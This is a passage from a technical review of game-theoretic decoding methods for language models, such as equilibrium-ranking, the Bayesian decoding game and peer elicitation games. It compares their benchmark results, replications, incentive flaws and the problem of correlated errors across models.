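| ARC-Easy, 13B | 71.2 | 71.5 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 76.4 | +3.4 |
| ARC-Challenge, 7B | 47.3 | 47.4 | 56.5 | 42.7 | 58.3 | +1.8 |
| ARC-Challenge, 13B | 51.9 | 52.1 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 61.4 | +2.1 |
| RACE-Middle, 7B | 57.7 | 57.7 | 60.4 | 51.5 | 63.5 | +3.1 |
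| RACE-Middle, 13B | 60.1 | 60.2 | 64.8 | 58.3 | 68.6 | +3.8 |
| RACE-High, 7B | 46.4 | 46.3 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 56.4 | +3.3 |
| RACE-High, 13B | 47.9 | 48.4 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.8 | +3.9 |
| HHH, 7B | 59.3 | 57.9 | 67.4 | 70.1 | 71.5 | +1.4 |
| HHH, 13B | 60.2 | 59.7 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 | −8.1 |

Equilibrium-ranking averages 61.4% over the twelve rows, 7.9 points higher than generative ranking's 53.5%. Choosing the better starting policy in each row would already gain 6.2 of those points, and the game adds 1.6. This comparison slightly understates the game's benefit, since a user wouldn't know in advance which starting policy was better. Always using self-contrastive ranking would average 57.8%, and the game would add 3.6 points. By these two measures, the game contributes between a fifth and a little under half of the average gain.

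Equilibrium-ranking raises LLaMA-7B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 47.3% to 58.3%. Self-contrastive ranking, which needs only a second prompt and a division, reaches 56.5%, or 9.2 of the 11 points gained. On MMLU, equilibrium-ranking seems to add 9.5 points for the same model, but ranking answers by the model's verdicts alone does slightly better.

The MMLU result counts in the game's favour in one respect, because the generator was hardly better than guessing and combining it with the discriminator lowered accuracy by only half a point. On ARC-Easy, the 7B discriminator was the weak player, at 52.5%, and equilibrium-ranking still beat both starting policies. Jacob and colleagues describe this tolerance of one poor player as a strength of the method, and most rows of the table support that description.

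HHH with the 13B model is the exception. The discriminator started at 69.2% and the generator at 57.9%. After the game both scored 61.1%, so the discriminator's accuracy had fallen most of the way to the generator's initial level. Jacob and colleagues report that different penalties, $\lambda_G = 0.01$ and $\lambda_D = 1.0$, raise the score to 70.6%. Those settings let the generator move freely and hold the discriminator close to its initial policy, so the result is little more than the discriminator's own ranking. Choosing them also requires knowing which player is more accurate, which has to be tested on questions with known answers.

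The comparison omits an obvious baseline, which is ranking candidates by the product of the two starting policies. Mutual-information ranking multiplies the scores before the contrastive correction, so it keeps the generator's uncorrected preferences. Multiplying the corrected scores instead would take one operation per candidate. Without this baseline, we can't tell whether the extra two to four points in most rows come from the game or just from using both corrected scores.

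The generative baseline for ARC-Easy is also lower than it might be. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) report 72.8% for LLaMA-7B with generative ranking in *LLaMA*, the paper that introduced the models. Jacob and colleagues got 68.2% and attribute such gaps to differences in implementation. Their equilibrium-ranking score of 71.5% is above their own baseline but below the original one. On ARC-Challenge and RACE-High, the two papers' generative scores are within a point of each other, so the larger gains there don't depend on a low baseline.

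The questions themselves partly explain the discriminator's poor results on ARC. In *In Case You Missed It*, Borchmann (2024) used GPT-4o to classify them and estimated that 31% of ARC-Challenge and 21% of ARC-Easy are hard to answer without seeing all the options. One question is which item most likely has the greatest mass. A discriminator that sees only the answer "puppy" can't tell whether it is correct, because it is right if the other options are a chicken and a lizard but wrong if they are a horse and an elephant.

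### Answers the model writes itself

Jacob and colleagues sampled ten answers to each TruthfulQA question and ranked them. They counted an answer as right if its wording overlapped more with a list of correct reference answers than with a list of incorrect ones, which is a crude test of truth. With LLaMA-7B, all the ranking methods scored between 34.2% and 34.9%, and self-contrastive ranking scored highest. With LLaMA-13B, a single answer made of the most likely token at each step scored 33.1%, discriminative ranking scored 39.1%, and the two versions of equilibrium-ranking scored 39.8% and 38.6%. The standard deviation between runs was 1.4 to 2.2 points for those three rankings, so the results don't show whether equilibrium-ranking is more accurate than discriminative ranking.

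Given eight worked examples, the model wrote 20 step-by-step solutions to each GSM8K problem. The simplest way to combine them is a majority vote on the final answer, known as self-consistency. The other methods score each solution, add up the scores of solutions with the same final answer, and pick the answer with the highest total.

| GSM8K | Single solution | Majority vote | Self-contrastive | Discriminative | Equilibrium (generator) | Equilibrium (discriminator) |
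|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 10.8 | 14.7 | 13.4 | 15.0 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 14.9 | 22.5 | 23.1 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 23.0 |

Voting accounts for nearly all the improvement. The discriminator's version of equilibrium-ranking adds 0.4 points for the smaller model and 0.5 for the larger, no more than the usual variation between runs. With the smaller model, both self-contrastive ranking and the generator's version do worse than a plain vote. Both methods need generated wrong answers, so this result is consistent with the trouble MIT News mentions in generating them.

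Drawing more samples may be a better use of computation than the game. Touvron and colleagues raised LLaMA-13B's score on GSM8K from 17.8% to 29.3% by voting over 100 solutions, a gain of 11.5 points. Jacob and colleagues gained 7.6 points by voting over 20. The set-ups differ, as the single-solution scores show, but the 3.9-point difference between the gains is far larger than anything the game added.

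### The comparison with PaLM-540B

Jacob and colleagues claim in their abstract that LLaMA-7B with equilibrium-ranking outperforms LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B on multiple benchmarks. PaLM-540B was a Google model with 540 billion parameters, nearly 80 times as many as LLaMA-7B. The scores for the two large models come from Touvron and colleagues, who took PaLM's from Google's paper. Both models were tested zero-shot, meaning that the prompt contained no example questions with answers.

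| Test | LLaMA-7B, self-contrastive | LLaMA-7B, equilibrium | LLaMA-13B, equilibrium | LLaMA-65B | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 69.5 | 71.5 | 76.4 | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.5 | 58.3 | 61.4 | 56.0 | 53.0 |
| RACE-Middle | 60.4 | 63.5 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 68.1 |
| RACE-High | 53.1 | 56.4 | 62.8 | 51.6 | 49.1 |

The 7B model loses to PaLM by about five points on two of the four tests but beats it on the other two, ARC-Challenge and RACE-High. Self-contrastive ranking alone also beats both large models on those two tests, so the game isn't necessary for the headline result that a small model can beat larger ones.

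The table compares small models using an improved ranking method with large models using an ordinary one, so it can't show how much model size matters when both use the same method.

The large models' scores also depend heavily on the prompt. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that PaLM, given one example in the prompt, scores 60.1% on ARC-Challenge and 52.1% on RACE-High. That beats LLaMA-7B with equilibrium-ranking on ARC-Challenge but not on RACE-High.

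Listing the options has a much larger effect. Borchmann measured LLaMA-65B on ARC-Challenge at 55.6% when the model scored each option without seeing the others, and at 70.2% when the prompt showed all of them. This 14.6-point difference exceeds equilibrium-ranking's gain for LLaMA-7B. The published 56% for LLaMA-65B matches the first result, so the larger model scored below the smaller one in a format that badly understated its ability.

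The format used for the small models is less clear. Jacob and colleagues say that generative querying includes the list of candidate answers in the prompt, which would have been an advantage. But their plain generative score for LLaMA-7B on ARC-Challenge, 47.3%, is almost the same as Touvron and colleagues' 47.6%, so the ARC prompts may have left the list out.

The advantage over PaLM disappears when the model has to work out an answer. On GSM8K, PaLM-540B scored 56.5%, while LLaMA-13B with equilibrium-ranking scored 23.0%. Even on MMLU, equilibrium-ranking doesn't always beat a prompt with five examples. LLaMA-13B scored 46.9% with the examples and 45.1% with equilibrium-ranking without examples. For LLaMA-7B, equilibrium-ranking did better, scoring 39.9% compared with 35.1% for the five examples.

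### A re-test on newer models

Ahmad Beirami, a Google researcher who was not involved in the work, told MIT News that the gains were promising and might lead to a "paradigm shift" in how language models produce text. Few researchers seem to have checked the gains since. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) published the only independent re-test in print, in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*. They used equilibrium-ranking as a baseline for their own method, in which several discriminators judge each answer and earn rewards based on comparisons with one another.

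The experiment used three newer models about the size of LLaMA-7B: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek's 7B chat model, and a 7B Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Each model chose an answer using the method being tested, and the three then voted. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Majority vote of three models | Generative | Discriminative | Mutual information | Equilibrium-ranking |
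|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.19 | 84.18 | 88.61 | 88.57 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.01 | 70.68 | 78.03 | 77.52 |
| MMLU | 59.98 | 50.75 | 59.85 | 59.66 |
| GPQA | 18.08 | 9.15 | 16.29 | 16.52 |

Equilibrium-ranking gains half a point over generative ranking on ARC-Challenge, where it had gained 11 points with LLaMA-7B. It gains 0.4 points on ARC-Easy, and loses 0.3 on MMLU and 1.6 on GPQA. Multiplying the raw generator and discriminator scores does slightly better than equilibrium-ranking on three of the four tests and requires no game. Chen and colleagues don't include self-contrastive ranking, but equilibrium-ranking starts from the same contrastive scores, so the contrastive correction and the game together added almost nothing to accuracy.

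In this test, the discriminators scored 4 to 9 points below the generators, and equilibrium-ranking scored about the same as the generators. A weak player again did little harm to the result, but this one added little that the generator didn't already have. This fits the simplest explanation of the original gains, that LLaMA's generative scores were poor and easy to improve. A related game for medical image questions also helped larger models less than smaller ones.

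The re-test has its own weaknesses. Changing one model's answer has no effect on the vote when the other two agree, so the combined scores don't show how each model was affected. Voting may also have been a poor choice for these three models, since Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts alone scored 62.72% on MMLU and 82.91% on ARC-Challenge, better than the three-model vote with equilibrium-ranking. The GPQA scores are weak evidence for or against any method. Random guessing would get 25%, but the vote on the models' verdicts scored only 9.15%, even though each model's verdicts scored at least 15% alone. The vote may have scored lower because three models can pick three different options, leaving no majority.

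Neither of two further papers replicates the equilibrium-ranking results. Zhang and colleagues list equilibrium-ranking beside their own decoding game, but they state that they follow Jacob and colleagues' scores, and the scores match in every row the two papers share. A later version of that work, *From Self-Check to Consensus* (2025), reports a 12.4% improvement on MMLU for DeepSeek-7B, but this is for the newer game, not equilibrium-ranking. The earlier version calculated such percentages relative to the baseline score, so 12.4% may mean fewer than 12.4 percentage points.

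As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of equilibrium-ranking on a frontier model of 2025 or 2026, or on a reasoning model that writes out its reasoning before the ranking. Chen and colleagues tested an R1-trained model, but they scored fixed options by their probability, so the model couldn't reason first. Closed models are hard to test because the companies that sell access to them often don't provide the probabilities the method needs. The original tests also leave little room for improvement. In Borchmann's measurements, Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, scored 91.3% on ARC-Challenge just from being shown all the options.

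### What the candidate set rules out

Equilibrium-ranking can return only an answer that is already on its list. Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct but Unselectable*, write the accuracy of any method that picks from a list as a product:

$$\text{accuracy} = P(\text{a correct answer is on the list}) \times P(\text{the method picks it} \mid \text{it is on the list})$$

In a multiple-choice test, the candidates always include the right answer because the examiner put it there. All of equilibrium-ranking's large gains come from tests of this kind. When the model writes its own candidates, they may all be wrong. If 60% of the lists contain a correct answer, even a perfect ranking can't raise accuracy above 60%.

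Sampling more answers raises the highest accuracy that ranking can reach, but only slowly for hard questions. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that $k$ attempts include a correct answer is $1-(1-p)^k$. For $p = 0.05$, this chance is 40% with the ten samples used for TruthfulQA and 64% with the 20 used for GSM8K. For $p = 0.001$, it is only 2% with 20 samples. Jacob and colleagues don't report how often their lists contained a correct answer, so the tiny gains on GSM8K could be due to poor ranking or too few correct solutions.

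A correct answer can also be on the list in a form that the ranking method can't use. Ma and colleagues studied small models whose candidate answers often broke off early or gave a number where the test required a letter. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, repairing the candidates without changing the selection method raised accuracy from 5.6% to 19.2%. That is still lower than random guessing would score, so this was an extreme case of faulty formatting. Ma and colleagues used other selection methods, but equilibrium-ranking could have the same problem whenever it ranks text that a model wrote.

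Repair doesn't guarantee the right choice either. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, repair put correct answers on more of the lists, but final accuracy fell by 0.85 points. In one example, the correct option was J. Three of the eight candidates gave A, one gave J, one gave F and three gave no readable answer, so a majority vote chose A. Scoring each solution may not help. Suppose a verifier gives the J solution 0.90 and each A solution 0.35. If the method adds up scores by final answer, as Jacob and colleagues do for GSM8K, it still chooses A, which totals 1.05 against 0.90 for J.

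## What stops the players from agreeing on a wrong answer?

Suppose the generator in the consensus game has come to send "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace 90% of the time when the coin shows "correct" and 10% of the time when it shows "incorrect". A discriminator that sees "Chicago" will then score nine times out of ten if it replies "correct", but only once in ten if it replies "incorrect". It therefore does better by replying "correct", even if its own initial probabilities reject Chicago.

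Chen and colleagues object that the consensus game isn't incentive-compatible. In economics, a set of rules is incentive-compatible if nobody can earn more by reporting something other than what they believe. In the consensus game, the discriminator's score depends on matching the coin, whatever it believes about Obama.

Jacob and colleagues discourage the Nairobi code by penalising players for leaving their initial policies. This penalty can fail even when the discriminator initially favours "incorrect" for Chicago. If the discriminator starts with a 20% probability that Chicago is correct, the limiting formula with $\lambda = 0.1$ multiplies its odds by $e^{5 \times (0.9 - 0.1)}$, or about 55, which raises the probability to 93%. The discriminator would still favour "incorrect" only if its initial probability had been below about 1.8%.

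When both players start out wrong, the penalty makes the problem worse by keeping them close to the wrong answer, while each player's support for it strengthens the other's. Both can easily start out wrong because their initial policies come from the same language model. Later researchers have tried to fix this by changing the players' rewards or adding more players.

### The Bayesian decoding game

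Zhang and colleagues define collusion as an equilibrium in which the generator's choice is unrelated to its instruction. Their Bayesian decoding game therefore aims for a separating equilibrium, which rules out a generator that sends Honolulu whichever side the coin shows. A separating equilibrium can still use the Nairobi code, which distinguishes the two instructions perfectly but reverses them.

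The new game also demands more than matching labels. The players earn a point only if they rank every candidate in the same order, and they lose the largest difference between their scores for any one candidate:

$$u = \mathbb{1}[O_G = O_D] - \max_{y} \left| a_G(y \mid \text{correct}) - a_D(\text{correct} \mid y) \right|$$

Here $O_G$ and $O_D$ are the two rankings, $a_G$ and $a_D$ are the players' current probabilities, and the first term is 1 if the rankings match and 0 otherwise. If the generator's probabilities for three cities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the discriminator's are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their payoff is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the discriminator's are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 instead, the rankings differ and the payoff is −0.2.

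Zhang and colleagues prove that a game with $n$ candidates has $n!$ equilibria, one for each possible ranking. A four-option question therefore has 24, compared with 14 perfect-scoring codes in the consensus game. Six of the 24 rank the right answer first, so picking an equilibrium at random would be no better than guessing. The result again depends on where the players start and how they move.

They move differently from the players in the consensus game, who respond to the average of everything the other has done and always refer back to their initial policies. In the Bayesian decoding game, each player responds only to the other's last move and adjusts its own latest policy:

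$$a_G^{(t+1)}(y \mid v) \propto \exp\left\{ \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\, a_D^{(t)}(v \mid y) + \lambda_G \log a_G^{(t)}(y \mid v)}{1/(\eta_G t) + \lambda_G} \right\}$$

The initial policy therefore only sets where the players start, and nothing pulls them back to it later. With $\lambda$ and $\eta$ both at 0.4, its direct weight in the exponent falls below a thousandth after six updates. After that, it matters only through its effect on the other player in the opening rounds. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless state that the players end up near a mixture of their two starting policies.

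With those settings and the starting numbers from the earlier worked example, both players rank Honolulu first, Chicago second and Nairobi third after only two updates. They agree faster than in the consensus game, where the generator eventually went back to preferring Chicago. But the generator's probabilities are then 0.342, 0.338 and 0.319, so it prefers Honolulu only very slightly. If Honolulu and Chicago swapped starting numbers, the players would agree on Chicago just as quickly.

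A further check follows once the rankings match. The method labels the top half of the candidates correct and the bottom half incorrect, so on a four-option question two options count as correct even though only one can be. It then gives each candidate a second score between 0 and 1, called a disambiguity metric, for how clearly it answers the prompt. The two scores are blended with a weight $\eta$ (a different quantity from the learning rate):

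$$\text{reliability}(y) = \eta \cdot \text{clarity}(y) + (1 - \eta) \cdot \text{correctness}(y)$$

The method raises $\eta$ until a candidate from the bottom half overtakes one from the top half. Suppose the weakest "correct" candidate has a correctness score of 0.30 and a clarity of 0.2, while the strongest "incorrect" one has 0.25 and 0.8. They swap places once $\eta$ passes about 0.08. Zhang and colleagues call candidates that swap in this way "specious" and treat the ones at the top and bottom of the ranking as valid. The check can catch a muddled answer near the cut-off, but it will miss a clear, fluent and false answer that both players rank first.

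### How much the new game adds

The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly with each method.

| Test | Equilibrium-ranking, 7B | Bayesian game, 7B | Equilibrium-ranking, 13B | Bayesian game, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39.9 | 40.5 | 45.1 | 46.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.5 | 75.3 | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 58.3 | 59.6 | 61.4 | 62.2 |
| RACE-High | 56.4 | 57.7 | 62.8 | 60.3 |

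The Bayesian decoding game averages 60.1%, equilibrium-ranking 59.0% and generative ranking 50.6%. Choosing the better of the two starting policies for each test and model would average 56.6%, so most of the gain over generative ranking doesn't require playing a game. The Bayesian decoding game scores higher in seven of the eight comparisons and 2.5 points lower in the other, RACE-High with the 13B model.

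The average lead of 1.1 points is hard to interpret because the equilibrium-ranking scores come from the earlier paper. The largest gain in the table is 3.8 points, for LLaMA-7B on ARC-Easy, but two teams' scores for ordinary generative ranking with that model and test differ by 4.6 points. Differences in implementation could therefore account for the entire 3.8-point gain.

When the model writes its own answers, the two games score about the same. On GSM8K, the Bayesian game scores 15.8% and equilibrium-ranking 15.1% with the 7B model, and 22.7% and 23.0% with the 13B model. On TruthfulQA with the 13B model, the Bayesian game scores 40.0% and the better version of equilibrium-ranking 39.8%.

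In the 2025 conference version, Zhang and colleagues still compare LLaMA-13B's 78.1% on ARC-Easy with PaLM-540B's 76.6%. This comparison has the same weaknesses as the one made for equilibrium-ranking. The only newer result in the abstract is the DeepSeek-7B improvement mentioned earlier.

The two teams also disagree about whether the consensus game converges. Zhang and colleagues say it has "no guarantee" of convergence. They show an example in which its players keep changing their rankings and need about 3,000 iterations to agree, while the players in their own game need fewer than 100. Jacob and colleagues saw good convergence in practice. They add that a small change to the penalty would make the players' final policies converge to a regularised Nash equilibrium, but they saw no need to try it.

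The disagreement is partly about what counts as convergence. Zhang and colleagues look for matching rankings, but the consensus game can settle completely without them, as it did in the earlier worked example. One example and a general remark don't show how often the game fails to settle on real questions. Convergence wouldn't make the answer right in either game, so the dispute matters little for accuracy.

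### A version for medical images

When the model writes its own candidates, the Bayesian decoding game can continue unnecessarily. If the list contains both "liver" and "hepatic region", the players may agree on the organ but rank the two phrases differently, and the game requires their rankings to match exactly. *Wasserstein Equilibrium Decoding for Reliable Medical Visual Question Answering* replaces the exact match with a measure that takes meaning into account.

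The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one set of probabilities into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels:

$$W_1 = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij} D_{ij}$$

Here $\gamma_{ij}$ is the probability moved from candidate $i$ to candidate $j$, and $D_{ij}$ is the difference in meaning between them. A separate biomedical language model supplies $D_{ij}$. Suppose it is 0.05 between "liver" and "hepatic region", and 0.6 between "liver" and "spleen". If the only difference between the players is that one puts 0.1 more probability on "liver" and the other puts 0.1 more on "hepatic region", the distance between the players is 0.005. If the second player puts that 0.1 on "spleen" instead, the distance is 0.06.

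The game then divides this distance by the discriminator's separation, the smallest difference between its probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect" for any candidate. Play stops when the result falls below 0.2. With a separation of 0.1, the disagreement over names gives 0.05 and play stops, while the disagreement over organs gives 0.6 and play continues. The division prevents the game from stopping early just because the discriminator is undecided about everything. The new rule cuts the average number of iterations from 25.2 to 20.2 and leaves accuracy about the same.

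The experiments tested five small models that accept images, with up to eight sampled answers per question. VQA-RAD has questions about radiology images, and PathVQA about pathology images. The table gives the percentage of answers marked correct by another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, which allowed for synonyms. "Single" is one answer made by choosing the most likely token at each step, and "discriminator" is the candidate with the best verdict before the game starts.

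| Model | VQA-RAD: single | Discriminator | Game | PathVQA: single | Discriminator | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 33.5 | 35.7 | 37.0 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 36.5 | 40.9 | 40.3 | 8.0 | 13.3 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.5 | 39.8 | 39.3 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 12.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 40.0 | 40.8 | 42.3 | 18.9 | 23.0 | 23.9 |
| MedGemma-4B | 54.0 | 54.8 | 56.7 | 23.9 | 24.8 | 25.9 |

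On VQA-RAD, the game raises the 2B Qwen model's score by 3.5 points and lowers the 8B model's by 1.2. Across all ten comparisons, it gains an average of 2.5 points over a single answer. The discriminator alone gains 2.0 of those points, and for Qwen3-VL-4B the discriminator alone beats the game on both sets of questions. When answers are marked by exact wording, though, the game does better for that model on VQA-RAD, at 20.1% against 18.0%, so which method scores higher there depends on the marking scheme.

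The comparison also lacks a majority vote over the same eight samples, so some of the gain over a single answer may come from having more candidates to choose from.

### Paying several discriminators

Chen and colleagues' own solution, peer elicitation games, rewards several discriminators by comparing their verdicts on the same answers. The generator earns a reward when its instruction matches the majority verdict.

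The idea comes from peer prediction, a branch of economics that studies how to get honest reports when nobody can check them. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) gives reports about personal preferences and events in the far future as examples. Peer prediction rewards reports that carry information about other people's reports. It doesn't pay people just for agreeing, because they could then all give the same reply every time and still be paid.

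Peer elicitation games measure that information with a determinant. Take two discriminators and a batch of answers, and let $a$ be the number of answers that both call correct and $d$ the number that both call incorrect. Let $b$ and $c$ count the two kinds of disagreement. These four counts form a co-report matrix, whose determinant is

$$\det \begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix} = ad - bc$$

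The game splits the tasks into two batches, multiplies the two determinants, and adds up the products over all the other discriminators:

$$\text{payment}_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \det(M_1^{ij}) \cdot \det(M_2^{ij})$$

Suppose eight tasks are split into two batches of four, each with two right answers and two wrong ones. One discriminator, the peer, judges all eight accurately and reports honestly. The table shows what an equally accurate discriminator earns when its reports are compared with the peer's.

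| Its reports | $a, b, c, d$ in each batch | Determinant | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2, 0, 0, 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Always "correct" | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every label reversed | 0, 2, 2, 0 | −4 | 16 |

With two such peers, honest reporting would earn a total of 32. Always replying "correct" would earn 0 because it carries no information, which solves the problem of blind approval. Reversing every label would also earn 32, because the two negative determinants multiply to a positive number. Chen and colleagues prove that honest reporting earns the most on average, but with the same exception, since any consistent relabelling earns as much.

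Only the starting point can rule out the reversed code. Chen and colleagues keep each policy close to a reference policy that they assume to be truthful, for example by starting from a suitably trained model. The consensus game uses much the same anchor. A discriminator counts as "truthful" here if it reports its own judgement, even when that judgement is wrong.

The determinant measure suits small batches because it has an unbiased estimate from a finite sample, unlike Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of shared information. Eight tasks are therefore enough, and in theory four would do. However, the guarantee holds only on average. If two honest but error-prone discriminators get determinants of 4 and −2, each scores −8. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that honest reports can get negative scores under scoring rules of this kind, so a constant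 report, which always scores zero, will sometimes do better.

### Peer elicitation results

The experiment used the three 7B discriminators from the re-test of equilibrium-ranking. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, was also the generator. The discriminators played ten iterations on each group of eight tasks. Chen and colleagues compare the final majority vote with majority votes based on simpler methods. The table also includes the best single model, judged by its verdicts before the game.

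| Test | Best simpler vote | Best single model | Peer elicitation vote | Gain over best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6 | 90.4 | 91.8 | +1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0 | 82.9 | 87.0 | +4.1 |
| MMLU | 60.0 | 62.7 | 70.7 | +8.0 |
| GPQA | 18.1 | 17.4 | 22.5 | +5.1 |

These gains are larger than those either two-player game achieved over its best starting policy. But the choice of baseline makes them look larger on three of the tests, where Qwen2.5-7B alone beats every simpler vote. The gain on ARC-Challenge falls from 9.0 points to 4.1 when measured against that model. The GPQA result improves on a very poor score, since random guessing among four options would get 25%.

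Much of the change comes from weaker models catching up. On ARC-Challenge, the R1-trained Qwen model rises from 57.2% to 86.2%, while Qwen2.5-7B rises from 82.9% to 85.0%. In Chen and colleagues' table, Qwen2.5-7B starts as the strongest model on three of the four tests and finishes as the weakest on those three, although they describe it as the weakest at the start and the most accurate at the end.

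The MMLU results are the best evidence that the method does more than copy the strongest model, because all three models finish at 68% to 69%, well above the 62.7% the best one started with. A simpler method, averaging the models' probabilities for each option, might achieve this too. It would keep information that a majority vote discards, and it would need no payments. Chen and colleagues don't include it as a baseline.

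One of their examples shows how a shared mistake can persist. Asked for an example of learned behaviour, the generator offers a mouse running from a coyote, which is wrong. All three discriminators accept this answer at first. After the game, one has switched to "incorrect", but the other two still accept it, so it passes the majority vote.

### When the discriminators share a mistake

The guarantee for honest reporting assumes that the discriminators' judgements are independent once the truth is fixed, so if one accepts a false answer, the others are no more likely to accept it. Chen and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that the models run separately. But separate runs don't make errors independent if the models learned the same misconception from similar data.

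The eight-task example shows what happens when the assumption fails. Suppose both discriminators accept the same false answer in each batch. They agree on three "correct" labels and one "incorrect", so each determinant is 3 and the payment is 9. If one discriminator then corrects its mistake in both batches, the counts become 2, 1, 0 and 1, and each determinant falls to 2. Its payment drops to 4 even though it has become more accurate. Chen and colleagues found the same fault in the consensus game.

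Recent measurements suggest that language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from more than 350 models. In one collection of 71 models, when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

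The pattern recurs in specialised subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

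Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlation into a number of independent votes. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Nine judges from seven model families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.391, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Three discriminators with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 1.7. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, but on a second set of sentences the panel scored 77.7% and the best member 84.2%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would have been right almost always.

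People disagree about many of Kohli's sentences, and the right label was whatever most of 100 annotators chose, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. That caveat doesn't apply to competition mathematics, where Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2% of problems. A vote can't recover the right answer to those problems because none of the models gives it. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3%. The comparison rests on 17 problems, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

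In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu tested Bayesian truth serum, a close relative of the determinant payment. Each voter predicts how the others will vote, and the method uses these predictions to reward honest reports. With four language models judging 871 code review items, every variant was about a percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote. Liu attributes this partly to shared training data, which breaks the method's independence assumption. The variants did improve calibration, cutting a standard measure of calibration error by 21% to 32%.

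### What verdicts alone can reveal

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate of false agreement is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad \text{where } s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

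Two models that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 4% if their errors were independent, and 8.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.3. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes. On three of their tests, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. On simple factual statements, the figure was below 3%.

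Some of these shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models accept both claims, both models must have made a mistake. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their verdicts show the same pattern as those of two models that are right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that counts of unlabelled verdicts cannot determine how often this second error occurs without an assumption about which claims are true. The same ambiguity allows Honolulu and Chicago to be swapped in the consensus game and reversed labels to earn the full reward in peer elicitation.

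Choosing models from different companies reduces false agreement only slightly, if at all. Gorbett and colleagues also took verdicts from probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations instead of its reply. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Improving accuracy helped more. Replacing the models' replies with the first type of probe reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, almost entirely because the probes made fewer mistakes, but training them required labelled examples.

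## Can a model be trained so that its answers and verdicts agree?

The consensus game leaves a model's weights unchanged, so it has to resolve the same conflict each time someone asks the question. Training could instead change the weights so that the model's answers and verdicts agree, but it shouldn't require the model to write every answer it accepts. A good model should accept "myocardial infarction" but usually write "heart attack", and a training method that treats every rare answer as a conflict will penalise this correct behaviour.

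### When should answers and verdicts agree?

In 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues worked out how a model's answers and verdicts should be related by imagining an ideal agent that is unsure which answers are right. The agent gives a probability to every way of dividing the possible answers into right and wrong. Its verdict on an answer $y$, $p_V(y)$, is the total probability of the divisions that count $y$ as right. When it writes an answer, it chooses only among those it takes to be right, though it may prefer common wordings, and when asked for a wrong answer, it chooses only among those it takes to be wrong.

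Let $p_G(y)$ be the probability that the agent writes $y$ when the prompt asks for a correct answer, and $p_{G'}(y)$ the probability when the prompt asks for an incorrect one. Then

$$p_G(y) = p_V(y)\,a(y), \qquad p_{G'}(y) = \bigl(1-p_V(y)\bigr)\,b(y)$$

Here $a(y)$ is how often the agent offers $y$ as a right answer when it believes $y$ is right, and $b(y)$ is how often it offers $y$ as a wrong answer when it believes $y$ is wrong. Dividing one equation by the other gives the theorem, which holds for any verdict strictly between 0 and 1:

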